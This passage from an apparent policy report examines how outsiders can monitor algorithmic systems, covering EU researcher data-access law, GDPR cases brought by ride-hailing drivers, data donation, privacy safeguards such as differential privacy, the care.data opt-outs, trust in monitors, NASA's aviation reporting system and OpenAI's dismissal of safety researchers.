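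The duty to share public data is older, and the Commission has enforced it. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including €40 million for failing to give researchers access to public data. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes the decision, which a committee of the US House of Representatives had published. For five months after the duty took effect in 2023, X had no process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. Three employees handled the requests part-time. X also steered rejected applicants towards its paid service, where the same data cost at least $5,000 a month.

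The Commission rejected most of X's reasons for denying researchers access. Researchers who want public data do not have to live in the EU or belong to an institution, and they may study how people use a platform as well as how the platform works. X may not forbid eligible researchers from scraping its public pages (copying them automatically with software).

In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply, although a board of the national coordinators had called it insufficient, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has until January 2027 to carry it out, more than three years after the duty began. The Commission has also reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok over public data.

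### What counts as data?

The Digital Services Act never defines "data". *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) analyses how companies have used that gap. It draws on ten submissions that companies made to a consultation on the rules for vetted access, and on the catalogues of available data they have published since. Amazon and Booking.com argued that data should mean only quantitative raw datasets, while X objected to sharing raw data. Meta insisted that nobody should have to create new data for researchers.

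The final rules are broader than most of the companies wanted. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) gives examples of data researchers can request, including what individual users saw and did, how a service personalises recommendations, and the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows different users different versions of a feature. Researchers can also request data that the catalogues leave out, but they first have to guess that it exists. Annabell found that Meta's and Google's catalogues mostly link to existing datasets and interfaces, while the retailer Zalando's includes A/B tests and documents on moderation.

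Meta's point is stronger than the argument for a narrow definition, because building new software to record something costs money and may mean collecting more about users than the company otherwise would. But a platform can refuse a request for data it does not have, so a company that never measures a harm does not have to provide data about it. An obligation to measure certain harms would have to come from elsewhere in the law, such as the Act's requirement to assess risks.

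### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Its duties start to apply by January 2027, according to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. From then on, vetted researchers can apply for OpenAI's non-public data. They could ask, for example, how often the method OpenAI uses to estimate psychosis and suicidal planning among users wrongly flags someone.

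It is unclear whether OpenAI would have to answer. The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, but many people use the chatbot without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the decision does not appear to separate the functions. The Commission designated Snapchat's social network but not its messaging service, a precedent that would help OpenAI keep ordinary chats out of the designation. But a search engine must also assess risks from its "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function is arguably one.

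Whether the duty covers more than search matters a great deal for early warning. The delusions that people described on Reddit built up over long conversations, few of which would look like a web search. If the duty covers only search, researchers could study which news sites ChatGPT cites but not the harm that most worried its users' families.

Paragraph 12 may not give them much either. A social network has millions of public posts, but ChatGPT's conversations are private unless a user shares one. Its public data may amount to little more than the answers researchers could get by typing in their own questions.

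### Who can see inside a high-risk system?

Neither version of the duty applies to the invented city's fraud software, which has no monthly users in the usual sense and is far below the threshold. The EU law for such software is the AI Act, which gives access to officials. Under Article 77, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality or data protection authority, can obtain the documentation the Act requires for a high-risk system when they need it for their work. If the documents do not show whether someone's rights have been infringed, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system. That authority has wider powers and can demand the source code under strict conditions.

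Researchers, journalists and claimants get no comparable right. The union could take its suspicion about shift work to the equality authority, which could request the documents and a test. But the authority would decide whether to pursue the complaint, and it must keep much of what it sees confidential. It might also reject the case as outside its remit, since working shifts is not a protected characteristic.

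There are reasons to give these powers only to officials. They already have a duty of confidentiality, and a company can challenge them in court if they overstep. The Digital Services Act still lets researchers get data if a regulator vets them first. The AI Act has no such procedure, even though a wrong decision about someone's benefits can do more harm than a bad recommendation on a shopping site.

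### Drivers who asked for their own data

People who can't demand a company's records may still be able to demand the data it holds about them. Under the EU's GDPR, anyone can ask an organisation for their personal data, and the organisation normally has a month to answer. If it makes significant decisions about them purely by automated means, it must also give them meaningful information about the logic involved.

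Drivers for Uber and Ola, a smaller ride-hailing company, used these rights to investigate the apps that gave them work. A British drivers' union supported them, as did Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that helps workers obtain and pool their data. When the companies withheld part of what the drivers had asked for, the drivers sued in Amsterdam. The district court rejected most of their claims in 2021, but on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely sided with them in three rulings.

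The companies argued that the drivers were abusing a privacy right by using it to gather evidence for a union. The court disagreed, since people do not have to justify a request for their own data. Uber said that employees had reviewed its decisions to dismiss several drivers for alleged fraud, which would have meant that the decisions were not purely automated. The court found that the employees' role was little more than symbolic. It ordered Uber to explain those decisions and how it allocated rides and set fares. It ordered Ola to disclose information about the scores it used to estimate how likely a driver was to commit fraud. It also found that trade secrets did not justify withholding an explanation from a driver who had lost his work.

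Claimants in the invented city could copy this almost exactly, because their fraud scores are much like Ola's. Pooled scores would also be more informative than pooled complaints. The office investigates 0.5% of claims each month, so among 500 union members it would open two or three cases a month, far too few to reveal a pattern, but all 500 members have a score. The union could compare each member's February and April scores and see whether the scores of shift workers rose while those of members with regular wages did not. Because this compares each member with herself, it matters less that the members aren't typical claimants.

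The office might refuse, since EU countries can restrict the right of access where it would undermine fraud detection. A claimant who knew what raised her score could hide it. That is a reasonable argument for withholding the score of someone currently under investigation, but a weak one for withholding last year's scores from everybody.

The larger problem is that the right of access can take years to enforce. The drivers waited almost three years for the appeal rulings, and in October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties because it had still not given two of them a proper explanation. Access may also become harder to get. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting organisations refuse requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Depending on how courts interpret "abuse", that could revive the argument Uber lost.

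The EU's Platform Work Directive gives workers some of this information without a lawsuit. Companies that organise work through an app must tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, and what kinds of data the systems use. Workers' representatives are entitled to more detail and can have an expert of their choice examine it. If the company has more than 250 workers in the country, it must pay the expert's reasonable costs. At least every two years, the company must also evaluate how these systems affect workers, with their representatives taking part.

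This comes close to what the claimants' union would want, which is data and a statistician who answers to the union, with someone else paying. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Drivers can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so in any country that missed the deadline they still have to rely on the GDPR. The directive covers only app-based work, and benefit claimants have no equivalent.

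### Collecting data without permission

Users can also give a monitor copies of what a system showed them, which researchers call data donation. Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026), in *MonitrLLM*, built a browser extension for this purpose. After a conversation with ChatGPT, the user fills in a short form about what she wanted and how it went, and rates her satisfaction from 1 to 5. She adds ChatGPT's share link to the conversation, and the software fetches the full text. It identifies her only by a random code, and she can review or delete her reports at any time. Other communities can change the questions on the form.

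In a two-week trial, 26 students at an American university submitted 206 reports, of which 194 were usable. They rated their satisfaction at 4.19 out of 5 on average, but failed to achieve what they wanted in 23.1% of the conversations. Conversations with several exchanges failed 2.5 times as often as those with one. A company that saw only the ratings, or counted long conversations as a sign of interest, could easily overestimate how well it served these users.

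The trial can't show how often ChatGPT fails users in general, because few students took part, they chose which conversations to report, and the researchers asked them to leave out sensitive ones. A monitor would most need those sensitive conversations to study mental health. Someone experiencing a delusion is also unlikely to report the conversation as a failure. The tool also depends on OpenAI, because it can only fetch conversations through ChatGPT's sharing links, a feature the company could remove.

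Monitors don't need volunteers if they use test accounts, like the profiles that could reveal who misses a job advert, but many websites forbid such accounts. In 2020 an American court considered a plan by two computer scientists, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, to test job sites for discrimination with invented job seekers. It concluded that breaking the sites' terms of use this way would not be a crime under federal computer law, though a company might still sue for breach of contract or close the accounts. In the invented city, this method would be much riskier, since anyone who submits a claim for an invented person commits benefit fraud. So the university team can test its paired claims only if the office lets the team use a copy of the software.

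Scraping gives a monitor far more data than donation does, but only data that is public. Under the Commission's reading of Article 40, eligible researchers don't need to ask a platform before scraping it. Marsh and Seiling point out that the platform may still detect and block these researchers, who would then have to prove their eligibility before continuing.

### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

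The best-known conflict over data donation began in 2020, when researchers at New York University asked Facebook users to install a browser extension called Ad Observer. It copied the adverts each volunteer saw, along with Facebook's explanation for showing them to that person, and sent them to a public database, the Ad Observatory. Facebook already published an archive of political adverts, but it left out how advertisers targeted them, as well as adverts that Facebook had failed to identify as political.

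In October 2020, weeks before the US presidential election, Facebook told the team to stop collecting data. In August 2021 it disabled the personal accounts of the team's researchers, including Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy. This also cut off their access to CrowdTangle and Facebook's advert archive, which they were using in other work. Monitors that collect data without a company's permission can therefore lose access to data the company had let them use.

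Facebook said it had to act because of a privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. The agency publicly contradicted this two days later, writing that the settlement did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook also objected that the extension collected information about people who had not agreed to it. Most of these were advertisers, whose names and messages were already public. Mozilla, which had reviewed the extension's code before recommending it to Firefox users, said the extension did not collect personal posts or information about the volunteers' friends.

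Cases like this led to proposals for a legal "safe harbour", a rule that protects researchers from lawsuits if they meet certain conditions. In 2018 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University asked Facebook to add one to its terms of use. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill three US senators presented in 2021, would have created one for researchers and journalists who take care to protect people's privacy. In 2024 a group led by Shayne Longpre proposed a version for AI companies, many of which forbid users to test a model's safeguards. The companies would promise not to sue people who test safeguards in good faith and not to suspend their accounts. Without the promise about accounts, a company could still stop a researcher's work without suing her.

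Someone still has to decide who is acting in good faith. A person who tries to get weapon instructions from a chatbot may be a researcher or a criminal, and the company sees the same messages from both. Longpre's group suggested that independent bodies such as universities could vouch for researchers in advance. That would leave out people without a university affiliation, unless a union or a patients' group could vouch for its members too.

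### Privacy and security objections

Companies often cite the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal when they argue against sharing data. An academic had used a personality quiz on Facebook to collect data about up to 87 million people, including quiz takers and their friends, and passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Almost none of these people had agreed to this, and Facebook's own rules had allowed the quiz to collect the friends' data. In the consultation that Annabell studied, Meta again questioned researchers' competence to handle data.

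According to Bruns, Weller replies that platforms regularly sell paying customers the data they call too sensitive for researchers. This is a good answer for public posts, which X will supply to anyone who can afford them, but a weaker one for private conversations with a chatbot, which need real safeguards. Goanta and Iamnitchi had good reason to resent the conditions in Article 40, yet they accept that access to such sensitive data should carry a high burden of proof.

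Security is the stronger objection when the data would help someone defeat the system. A full description of a fraud model, for example, would help fraudsters. But the monitor needs to see this information and doesn't have to publish it. Researchers can analyse the data on the computer where it is stored and take away only totals.

Who runs that computer also matters. Amsterdam ran the journalists' tests itself, so the journalists depended on the city's staff for every answer. The invented city could instead send a copy of its records to the national inspectorate and let the university and the union's statistician work on them there. The office then could not see their questions or choose which ones to answer.

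## How can monitoring avoid harming the people it is meant to protect?

The union's statistician could use a copy of the invented city's records to find the fault that affects shift workers, because the records include wages. But she could not find a similar fault that affects an ethnic minority if the benefits office has never recorded ethnicity. Someone would have to collect that information first, and whoever held it could use it against the claimants.

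Records of nationality harmed parents in the Dutch child care benefits scandal. The tax authority had kept records of people's second nationalities long after it needed them, and its risk software treated foreign nationality as a sign of possible fraud. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021. Yet Amsterdam needed records of nationality to discover that the first version of Smart Check wrongly flagged foreigners more often than Dutch citizens.

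Disability and immigration status raise the same dilemma. To find out whether hiring software rejects disabled applicants more often, a monitor has to know which applicants are disabled, and an employer with that list could use it to reject them. Checking whether a chatbot gives asylum seekers worse advice than citizens would require a list of its users by immigration status, which the authorities could also use to find people to deport.

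### What EU law allows

The GDPR generally forbids organisations to process "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin and health (and therefore most information about disability), unless an exception applies. The original AI Act contained an exception for detecting bias, but only for providers of high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of the European Union's Digital Omnibus, replaced it with a broader one, Article 4a, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Article 4a also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and the providers and users of other AI systems. In the invented city, both the benefits office and its software supplier could rely on it.

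They may process such data only where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only under these conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- technical limits prevent reuse, and the organisation applies state-of-the-art security, including replacing names with codes;
- only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality have access, and the organisation documents that access;
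- no other party receives the data or gets access to it;
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- its records explain why it needed the data.

In January, the EU's data protection bodies asked for the processing to remain limited to what is strictly necessary, the National Law Review reported. The final text includes that limit.

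The conditions protect people from careless sharing, but they also leave the monitored party in charge. Under Article 4a, no other party may see the data, so the office could not give it to a university or the claimants' union without another legal ground, such as each claimant's explicit consent. Because the data must be deleted, an operator that wants to check next year whether the bias has returned may have to collect it all again. The new permission also doesn't oblige the office to look for bias.

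Immigration status is not in itself a special category of data, so the GDPR's ordinary rules apply to it but Article 4a's conditions don't. Yet for someone without papers, it may be the most dangerous information in the file.

### Four safeguards and what they cost

| Safeguard | How it would work in the invented city | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting less | The union asks about ethnicity only in a random sample, or not at all | It can't detect harm to a group it never asks about, and a sample contains few members of a small group |
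| Trusted intermediary | A separate body holds the records of disability, matches them to the fraud checks and returns only totals | Everyone depends on the competence and honesty of one body |
| Secure research environment | Researchers analyse the records inside a closed system, and staff check each result before it leaves | Checking takes time and money, and staff often withhold small counts |
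| Legal wall | A law forbids anyone to use monitoring records against a claimant | Inspectors can't act on some of the wrongdoing they see, and a later government can repeal the law |

Of these safeguards, only collecting less data still works if everybody else breaks the rules. The browser extension that Ojewale and colleagues built for reporting on ChatGPT requires no account, though it does collect whole conversations, which may reveal more about a person than a question about ethnicity would. Its form doesn't ask about ethnicity or disability. Without those questions, the trial could measure how often ChatGPT failed its users, but the form could not show whether it failed some groups more. Sampling also limits what monitors can learn about small groups. If the union surveyed 1,000 of the 40,000 claimants, it would expect to reach only ten members of a group that makes up 1% of them.

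Airbnb, the home rental company, has used an outside contractor since 2020 to help study discrimination by hosts. The contractor judges from photos and first names which race a host would probably perceive a guest to be, and Airbnb analyses these labels separately from people's accounts. It found that in 2021 guests perceived as Black succeeded in booking about 91% of the time, compared with 94% for guests perceived as white. Guests didn't have to declare their race, but Airbnb still chose what to study and what to publish.

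OpenSAFELY is a secure research environment for English patient records in which researchers never browse the records. They write their analysis using dummy data, and the system runs it on the real records. A public log lists what each team ran, which makes misuse easier to spot. Keeping researchers from browsing the records protects patients, but it also makes unexpected problems harder to find, and finding them is a large part of early warning.

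A law against sharing monitoring data with enforcement agencies is the most important safeguard when the danger comes from the state. Under an agreement published in 2017, NHS Digital, which held the English health service's central records, gave the Home Office the addresses of people suspected of immigration offences. Ministers suspended most of the sharing in 2018, after MPs objected that it would deter people from seeking care. The United States had stricter legal protection for its census data, but Congress lifted it during the Second World War, and in 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in Washington, D.C.

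Keeping monitoring records separate from casework can also prevent people from getting help. An inspector who sees in the records that the office has wrongly investigated a claimant might not be allowed to tell the caseworker. A sensible law would let the inspector contact the claimant, who could then decide whether to reopen the case.

### Hiding individuals with noise

Even totals can expose people. If the inspectorate publishes that 12 deaf claimants faced wrongful investigations in March, and a neighbour knows 11 of them, the neighbour can work out that there is a twelfth. Differential privacy reduces this risk by adding random noise to each figure before publication. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. Adding or removing any one person's data changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means more privacy and more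 noise.

For a simple count, the usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. The standard deviation of the noise is √2 ÷ ε. With ε = 0.5, that is

1.41 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 2.8

and about 95% of the time the noise moves the count by less than 6. If 400 people in a large group suffered the harm, the published figure will probably lie between 394 and 406, which is accurate enough for any purpose. A true count of 12 could easily appear as 7 or 17. If the count for the small group doubled from 6 to 12 between two months, a reader of the published figures could not confidently tell the increase from noise.

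The smallest groups therefore lose the most accuracy, although they may need monitoring most. The US standards institute warns in *NIST Finalizes Guidelines for Evaluating ‘Differential Privacy’ Guarantees to De-Identify Data* (2025) that these groups may even need extra noise because they stand out more in the data.

Publishing repeatedly makes the problem worse, because each new figure about the same people reveals a little more. For someone who appears in twelve monthly counts, each with ε = 0.5, the ε values add up to 6, and the guaranteed limit rises from a factor of 1.6 to about 400. The inspectorate could instead publish one total for the year. A total of 144 with the same noise would be quite precise, but the warning might come many months late. The inspectorate could also act on the exact monthly counts in private and publish only the noisy ones, but outsiders would then have to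 trust its stated reason for acting.

Without noise, the public may get no figure at all. Wang's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration banned the Census Bureau from adding noise to its statistics. Bureau officials have since conceded that the ban will make some data impossible to publish, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) warns that the losses could include figures on race and ethnicity.

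### Data about a group

Differential privacy protects individuals, but accurate statistics can harm a whole group. In 1942 the Census Bureau gave the US Army counts of Japanese Americans by city block. The counts contained no names, but they helped the army remove people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast. The noise that differential privacy adds would have made little difference in neighbourhoods where hundreds of Japanese Americans lived.

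For this reason, some Indigenous peoples claim rights over data as groups. First Nations in Canada developed the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession) in the late 1990s, while running their own health survey. Under these principles, a community collectively owns information about itself, controls how others collect and use it, and can get access to it wherever it is held. Possession, or physical custody of the data, makes the other three enforceable. The CARE principles, which an international alliance of Indigenous researchers and advocates published in 2019, are broader: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They were a response to the open data movement, which focuses on making data easy to share rather than on who gains from the sharing.

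Ontario shows how this can work. In 2012 the Chiefs of Ontario, which represents First Nations in the province, signed an agreement with ICES, a research institute that holds Ontario's health records. The agreement let researchers match these records to the federal register of First Nations people and had a First Nations committee review the studies that used the match. These studies have shown that diabetes is more common among First Nations people in Ontario and starts earlier. Researchers could not have measured this from the health records alone, which don't say who is First Nations. The arrangement falls short of full OCAP because ICES keeps the data. It also relies on a register that the Canadian government defined, so it leaves out Indigenous people without registered status.

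Anyone's claim to consent on behalf of a group is weaker when the group is broad and loosely connected. First Nations have governments that can negotiate for them, though members may dispute a particular leader's authority. Shift workers, disabled people and undocumented migrants have no comparable governments. A claimants' union can speak for its members, but most of the people with a stake in the data may never have joined it.

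Members will also disagree. One reasonable rule is to require approval from both the group and each person, so that leaders can refuse an abusive study but can't volunteer anyone's records. This only partly protects a member who wants to stay out. If 900 of 1,000 people take part and the study finds a high rate of fraud in the group, the finding will harm the other 100 too. The rule also doesn't help a member who wants monitoring that the leaders refuse. Leaders might refuse because the results would embarrass them, for example by showing that women in the community fare worse than men. It would be safer to let a group's representatives set conditions and delay a study, with an appeal to an independent body, than to give them an absolute veto over studies that could reveal harm.

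### The care.data programme

England tried to build a national monitoring database on the assumption that patients would agree. A 2012 law created the Health and Social Care Information Centre, later renamed NHS Digital, and gave it the power to demand identifiable records from general practitioners (GPs). Under a programme called care.data, the Centre planned to copy data from GPs' records every month, starting in spring 2014. According to *You hoped we would sleep walk into accepting the collection* (Sterckx, Rakic and colleagues, 2015), it would take each patient's NHS number, date of birth, postcode and sex, and coded information about referrals, prescriptions and other care. The identifiers would let the Centre link GP records to hospital records. Researchers could then look for patterns in disease and compare treatments.

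In January 2014 the NHS sent every household in England a leaflet about care.data, a scheme for sharing patients' data. It was unaddressed, and many people threw it away as junk mail. According to *The social licence for research* (Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods, 2015), the leaflet had no opt-out form, mentioned care.data only in a web link, and explained the benefits of sharing data but not the risks, although the Health and Social Care Information Centre acknowledged a small risk that someone could identify patients with rare diseases. It was also unclear who could use the data, and for what. In a survey of 1,400 people cited in *Media content analysis of general practitioners’ reactions to care.data*, only 23% remembered receiving the leaflet and 45% did not understand the scheme. Of 600 GPs, who were supposed to answer patients' questions, 80% felt they didn't know enough about it.

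NHS England suspended the programme in February 2014. Its director for patients and information, Tim Kelsey, said patients needed more time to learn about the programme and their right to object (Kelsey (2014), in *NHS England acts in response to concerns about information sharing*). Parliament then limited the release of data to health and social care purposes.

Patients could stop their data from leaving the GP's surgery for anything beyond their own care, or stop the Centre from passing identifiable data to others. By July 2016, about 1.49 million patients had registered the first objection and 1.26 million the second, according to *The challenge of opt-outs from NHS data* (Piel, Parkes and colleagues, 2018). Some registered both, so the total is between 1.5 and 2.8 million.

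For two years, the second objection had no effect. The Information Commissioner's Office's *Health and Social Care Information Centre (HSCIC)* (2016) records the regulator's finding that the Centre had not implemented the opt-outs. Think Digital Partners (2017) reports that there were an estimated 700,000 of them. The scheme's trusted intermediary had therefore broken the only promise patients could use.

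NHS England closed care.data in July 2016 without having uploaded any GP records. The official reason, given in the NHS's *Review of health and care data security and consent*, was that an independent review had proposed a stronger consent model than care.data's. By then the scheme had also lost the support of many patients and GPs.

Carter and colleagues conclude from care.data, which had a sound legal basis, that legal authority does not guarantee public acceptance. Care.data also shows that silence is poor evidence of consent, since a patient who never saw the leaflet had not agreed to anything. Not every opt-out expressed a patient's choice either. In a survey that Sterckx and colleagues quote, 31% of more than 400 GPs said they would opt their patients out themselves if the NHS refused to ask patients for consent first, although it was unlawful for GPs to do this. Piel and colleagues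 found 24 practices where more than half of the patients had opted out, and doubt that all of these patients had asked to.

### The records that remain

Losing a few per cent of patients would hardly matter if they left at random. *NHS national data opt-outs* (Tazare, Henderson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a study with an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a rare cancer. If 5% of people opted out at random, that chance would fall only to 78%.

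But some groups opt out more than others. In hospital outpatient data from 2015–16, 4.6% of Black patients had opted out of onward sharing, compared with 2.9% of white and 1.9% of Asian patients. Rates in different parts of England ranged from 0.6% to 11.5%. A monitor could partly correct for these differences, because it knows the ethnicity and location of the patients who remain in the data and roughly how many opted out.

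Monitoring can't correct for unrecorded differences between the patients who opt out and those who stay, such as whether people leave because the system harmed them. Suppose software misreads the scans of 100 patients out of 1,000. If 20 of these 100 opt out in anger, along with 27 of the other 900, fewer than 5% of all patients have left. But the remaining records show 80 errors among 953 patients, a rate of 8.4% when the true rate is 10%. Tazare and colleagues point out that nobody can measure how large this distortion is in practice, because that would require the records that patients have withdrawn.

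The damage also outlasts the programme that causes it. In 2021 the government announced another central database of GP records, again with little explanation, and 1.3 million people opted out in a single month. The national opt-out rate rose from 2.8% to 5.0%, and by January 2024 it was still 5.4%. About 60,000 more people opted out over four months in 2026. A health minister linked this to mistrust of Palantir, the American company that supplies the NHS's new data platform, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*. That July, NHS England had admitted that it did not disclose in its paperwork that Palantir's staff could see identifiable patient data, according to Stan (2026), in *NHS England admits it hid Palantir’s access to patient data*.

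The British Medical Association wanted care.data to use only the records of patients who had opted in. That would have respected patients' wishes better, but the records would probably have been fewer and less representative. The choice between opt-in and opt-out depends partly on whether the data already exist. For wages that the invented city's office already holds, an opt-out seems fair if each claimant gets a letter addressed to her by name that explains the risks and includes a form to return, and if someone outside the office checks that the opt-outs work. Ethnicity and disability would be new entries in the file, so the monitor should ask claimants for them and accept a refusal. It should not record immigration status at all if it can test the software with invented claims instead.

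## How is trust in a monitor built and lost?

A monitor needs three kinds of trust. People who report to it, such as claimants, patients or company employees, must believe that it will protect them. When the claimants' union asks a member for her ethnicity, for example, she has to decide whether to trust it with the answer. People who could act on the monitor's warnings, such as city councillors, must believe that the warnings are accurate. The monitored party must believe that the monitor won't leak or misuse what it finds. A law that compels disclosure makes this third kind less important, but an organisation that distrusts the monitor can still hand over as little as the law allows.

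A monitor can lose one group's trust by doing what earns another's. If the union promised to show the benefits office every report before publication, the office might let the union see more files, but some members might stop talking to the union.

### Trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, and in later talks, that people should trust only those who deserve it, and that "more trust" is the wrong aim. To judge who deserves trust, people need evidence they can assess for themselves. Trust in a dishonest or incompetent monitor does harm, because people stop looking for problems that the monitor has missed or hidden.

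But evidence of what? In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), the management researchers Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party without being able to control what it does. They name three grounds for it:

- ability, meaning the skill to do this particular job;
- benevolence, meaning that the other party wishes you well, apart from any profit to itself;
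- integrity, meaning that it keeps to principles you find acceptable.

In the invented city, the office's own analysts have plenty of ability, but a claimant may doubt their benevolence. She may trust her union's benevolence but doubt its ability. A councillor deciding whether to suspend the software probably cares most about a monitor's ability. The office probably cares most about its integrity before opening its files. The union could therefore impress the councillor by hiring a better statistician without reassuring the office.

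The psychologist Paul Slovic claimed that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. For *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), he asked 103 students to imagine 45 news events about a nuclear power plant near their homes and rate how much each would change their trust in its managers. Bad news had a much larger effect than good news. The only event that raised trust substantially was news of a community monitoring board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to shut the plant down.

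Students' responses to an imagined nuclear plant are weak evidence about trust in general, since many of the students may have already distrusted nuclear power. In a 2004 paper, Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon tested the claim by surveying 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news again had more effect on average, but the gap depended on people's earlier opinions. Those who already favoured the technology gave relatively more weight to good news. A mistake may therefore do less damage to a monitor that people already trust.

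People are partly right to lose trust in a monitor faster than they gain it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest monitor hides a serious finding in 1 report out of 100, a captured monitor does so in 1 out of 10, and hidden findings always come out eventually. One hidden finding then multiplies the odds that the monitor is captured by 0.10 ÷ 0.01 = 10, while one clean report divides those odds by only 0.99 ÷ 0.90 = 1.1. Since 1.1^24 is about 10, the monitor needs about 24 clean reports to make up for one hidden finding, which takes two years if it reports monthly.

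### Why American pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could fly once the controller cleared them to approach. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

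In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a programme for reporting such near misses and promised not to punish most of the people who used it. Pilots were reluctant to report because the FAA also investigates pilots and can suspend their licences. Even if the promise was sincere, a pilot who admitted flying at the wrong altitude had only the FAA's word that it would keep it.

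The FAA therefore asked NASA, the space agency, to take over. NASA understood aviation and had no power to punish pilots. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976, and it works like this:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin attendant sends NASA a report, with their name and contact details on a separate strip.
2. Analysts at NASA read it and may phone the reporter with questions. If the hazard is urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it, without naming the reporter.
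3. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the reporter, who now holds the only record of who wrote the report. It removes other identifying details and adds the report to a public database.
4. The FAA may not use the report to penalise the person who filed it. The exceptions are accidents and crimes, which NASA passes on to the authorities with the names attached.

If the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way, such as from radar, the pilot can produce the stamped strip. The FAA then records the violation but waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported it within ten days, did not break the rule on purpose, and has had no other violation in the past five years. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence. These limits encourage pilots to report quickly without protecting reckless ones.

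The FAA pays for the aviation safety reporting system that NASA runs, but NASA withholds reporters' names from the FAA. NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. Nobody can tell how many crashes the system has prevented, and voluntary reports can't be used to measure how common a hazard is. But the system shows that an operator can depend on a regulator for money and still win the trust of the people that regulator oversees.

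Pilots report their own mistakes, whereas claimants would mostly report someone else's. Separating the operator from the office that can stop their payments is the part of the design that suits claimants best. Immunity would matter more to a caseworker who had ignored signs that the fraud software was wrong. It would also matter to a claimant who once forgot to declare a week's wages and now fears that a complaint will lead someone to check their records.

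### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

An employee of an AI company who talks to an outside monitor has no equivalent of the stamped strip. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had let in to examine it.

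OpenAI says that the three employees it fired violated its policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the breach. It told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In a memo to staff, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI has not published what information it believes they shared, or with whom. Bloomberg reported that some of it concerned the architecture of the company's infrastructure (cited in Nolan, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, 2026).

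The three published a letter on 8 October in which they denied any impropriety in their dealings with METR. They also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to a news site. Each gave a different account of the reason:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property, and the letter adds that he removed sensitive details from materials before he shared them, as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) records.
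- Wang said that the company's reason was her access to an executive's email. By her account, she had needed it for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove it, which the department failed to do.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have had good grounds that it can't publish without repeating the leak, and it may also have enforced its rules more strictly against people who had become inconvenient. The law gives the three dismissed employees little help. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at LawAI, said on X that California protects employees who report concerns to the government or within the company, but not those who report them to private outside groups or the press. He added that the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety groups, though he had no firm view on whether these dismissals were right, Nolan reports.

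Companies invite in embedded evaluators such as METR partly so that they can talk to staff. But METR is a private organisation, so under Bullock's reading an employee who tells it too much has no legal protection. Pilots know the limits of their immunity before filing a report, but if OpenAI's staff don't know exactly what got Korbak dismissed, the cautious ones will say less than the rules allow.

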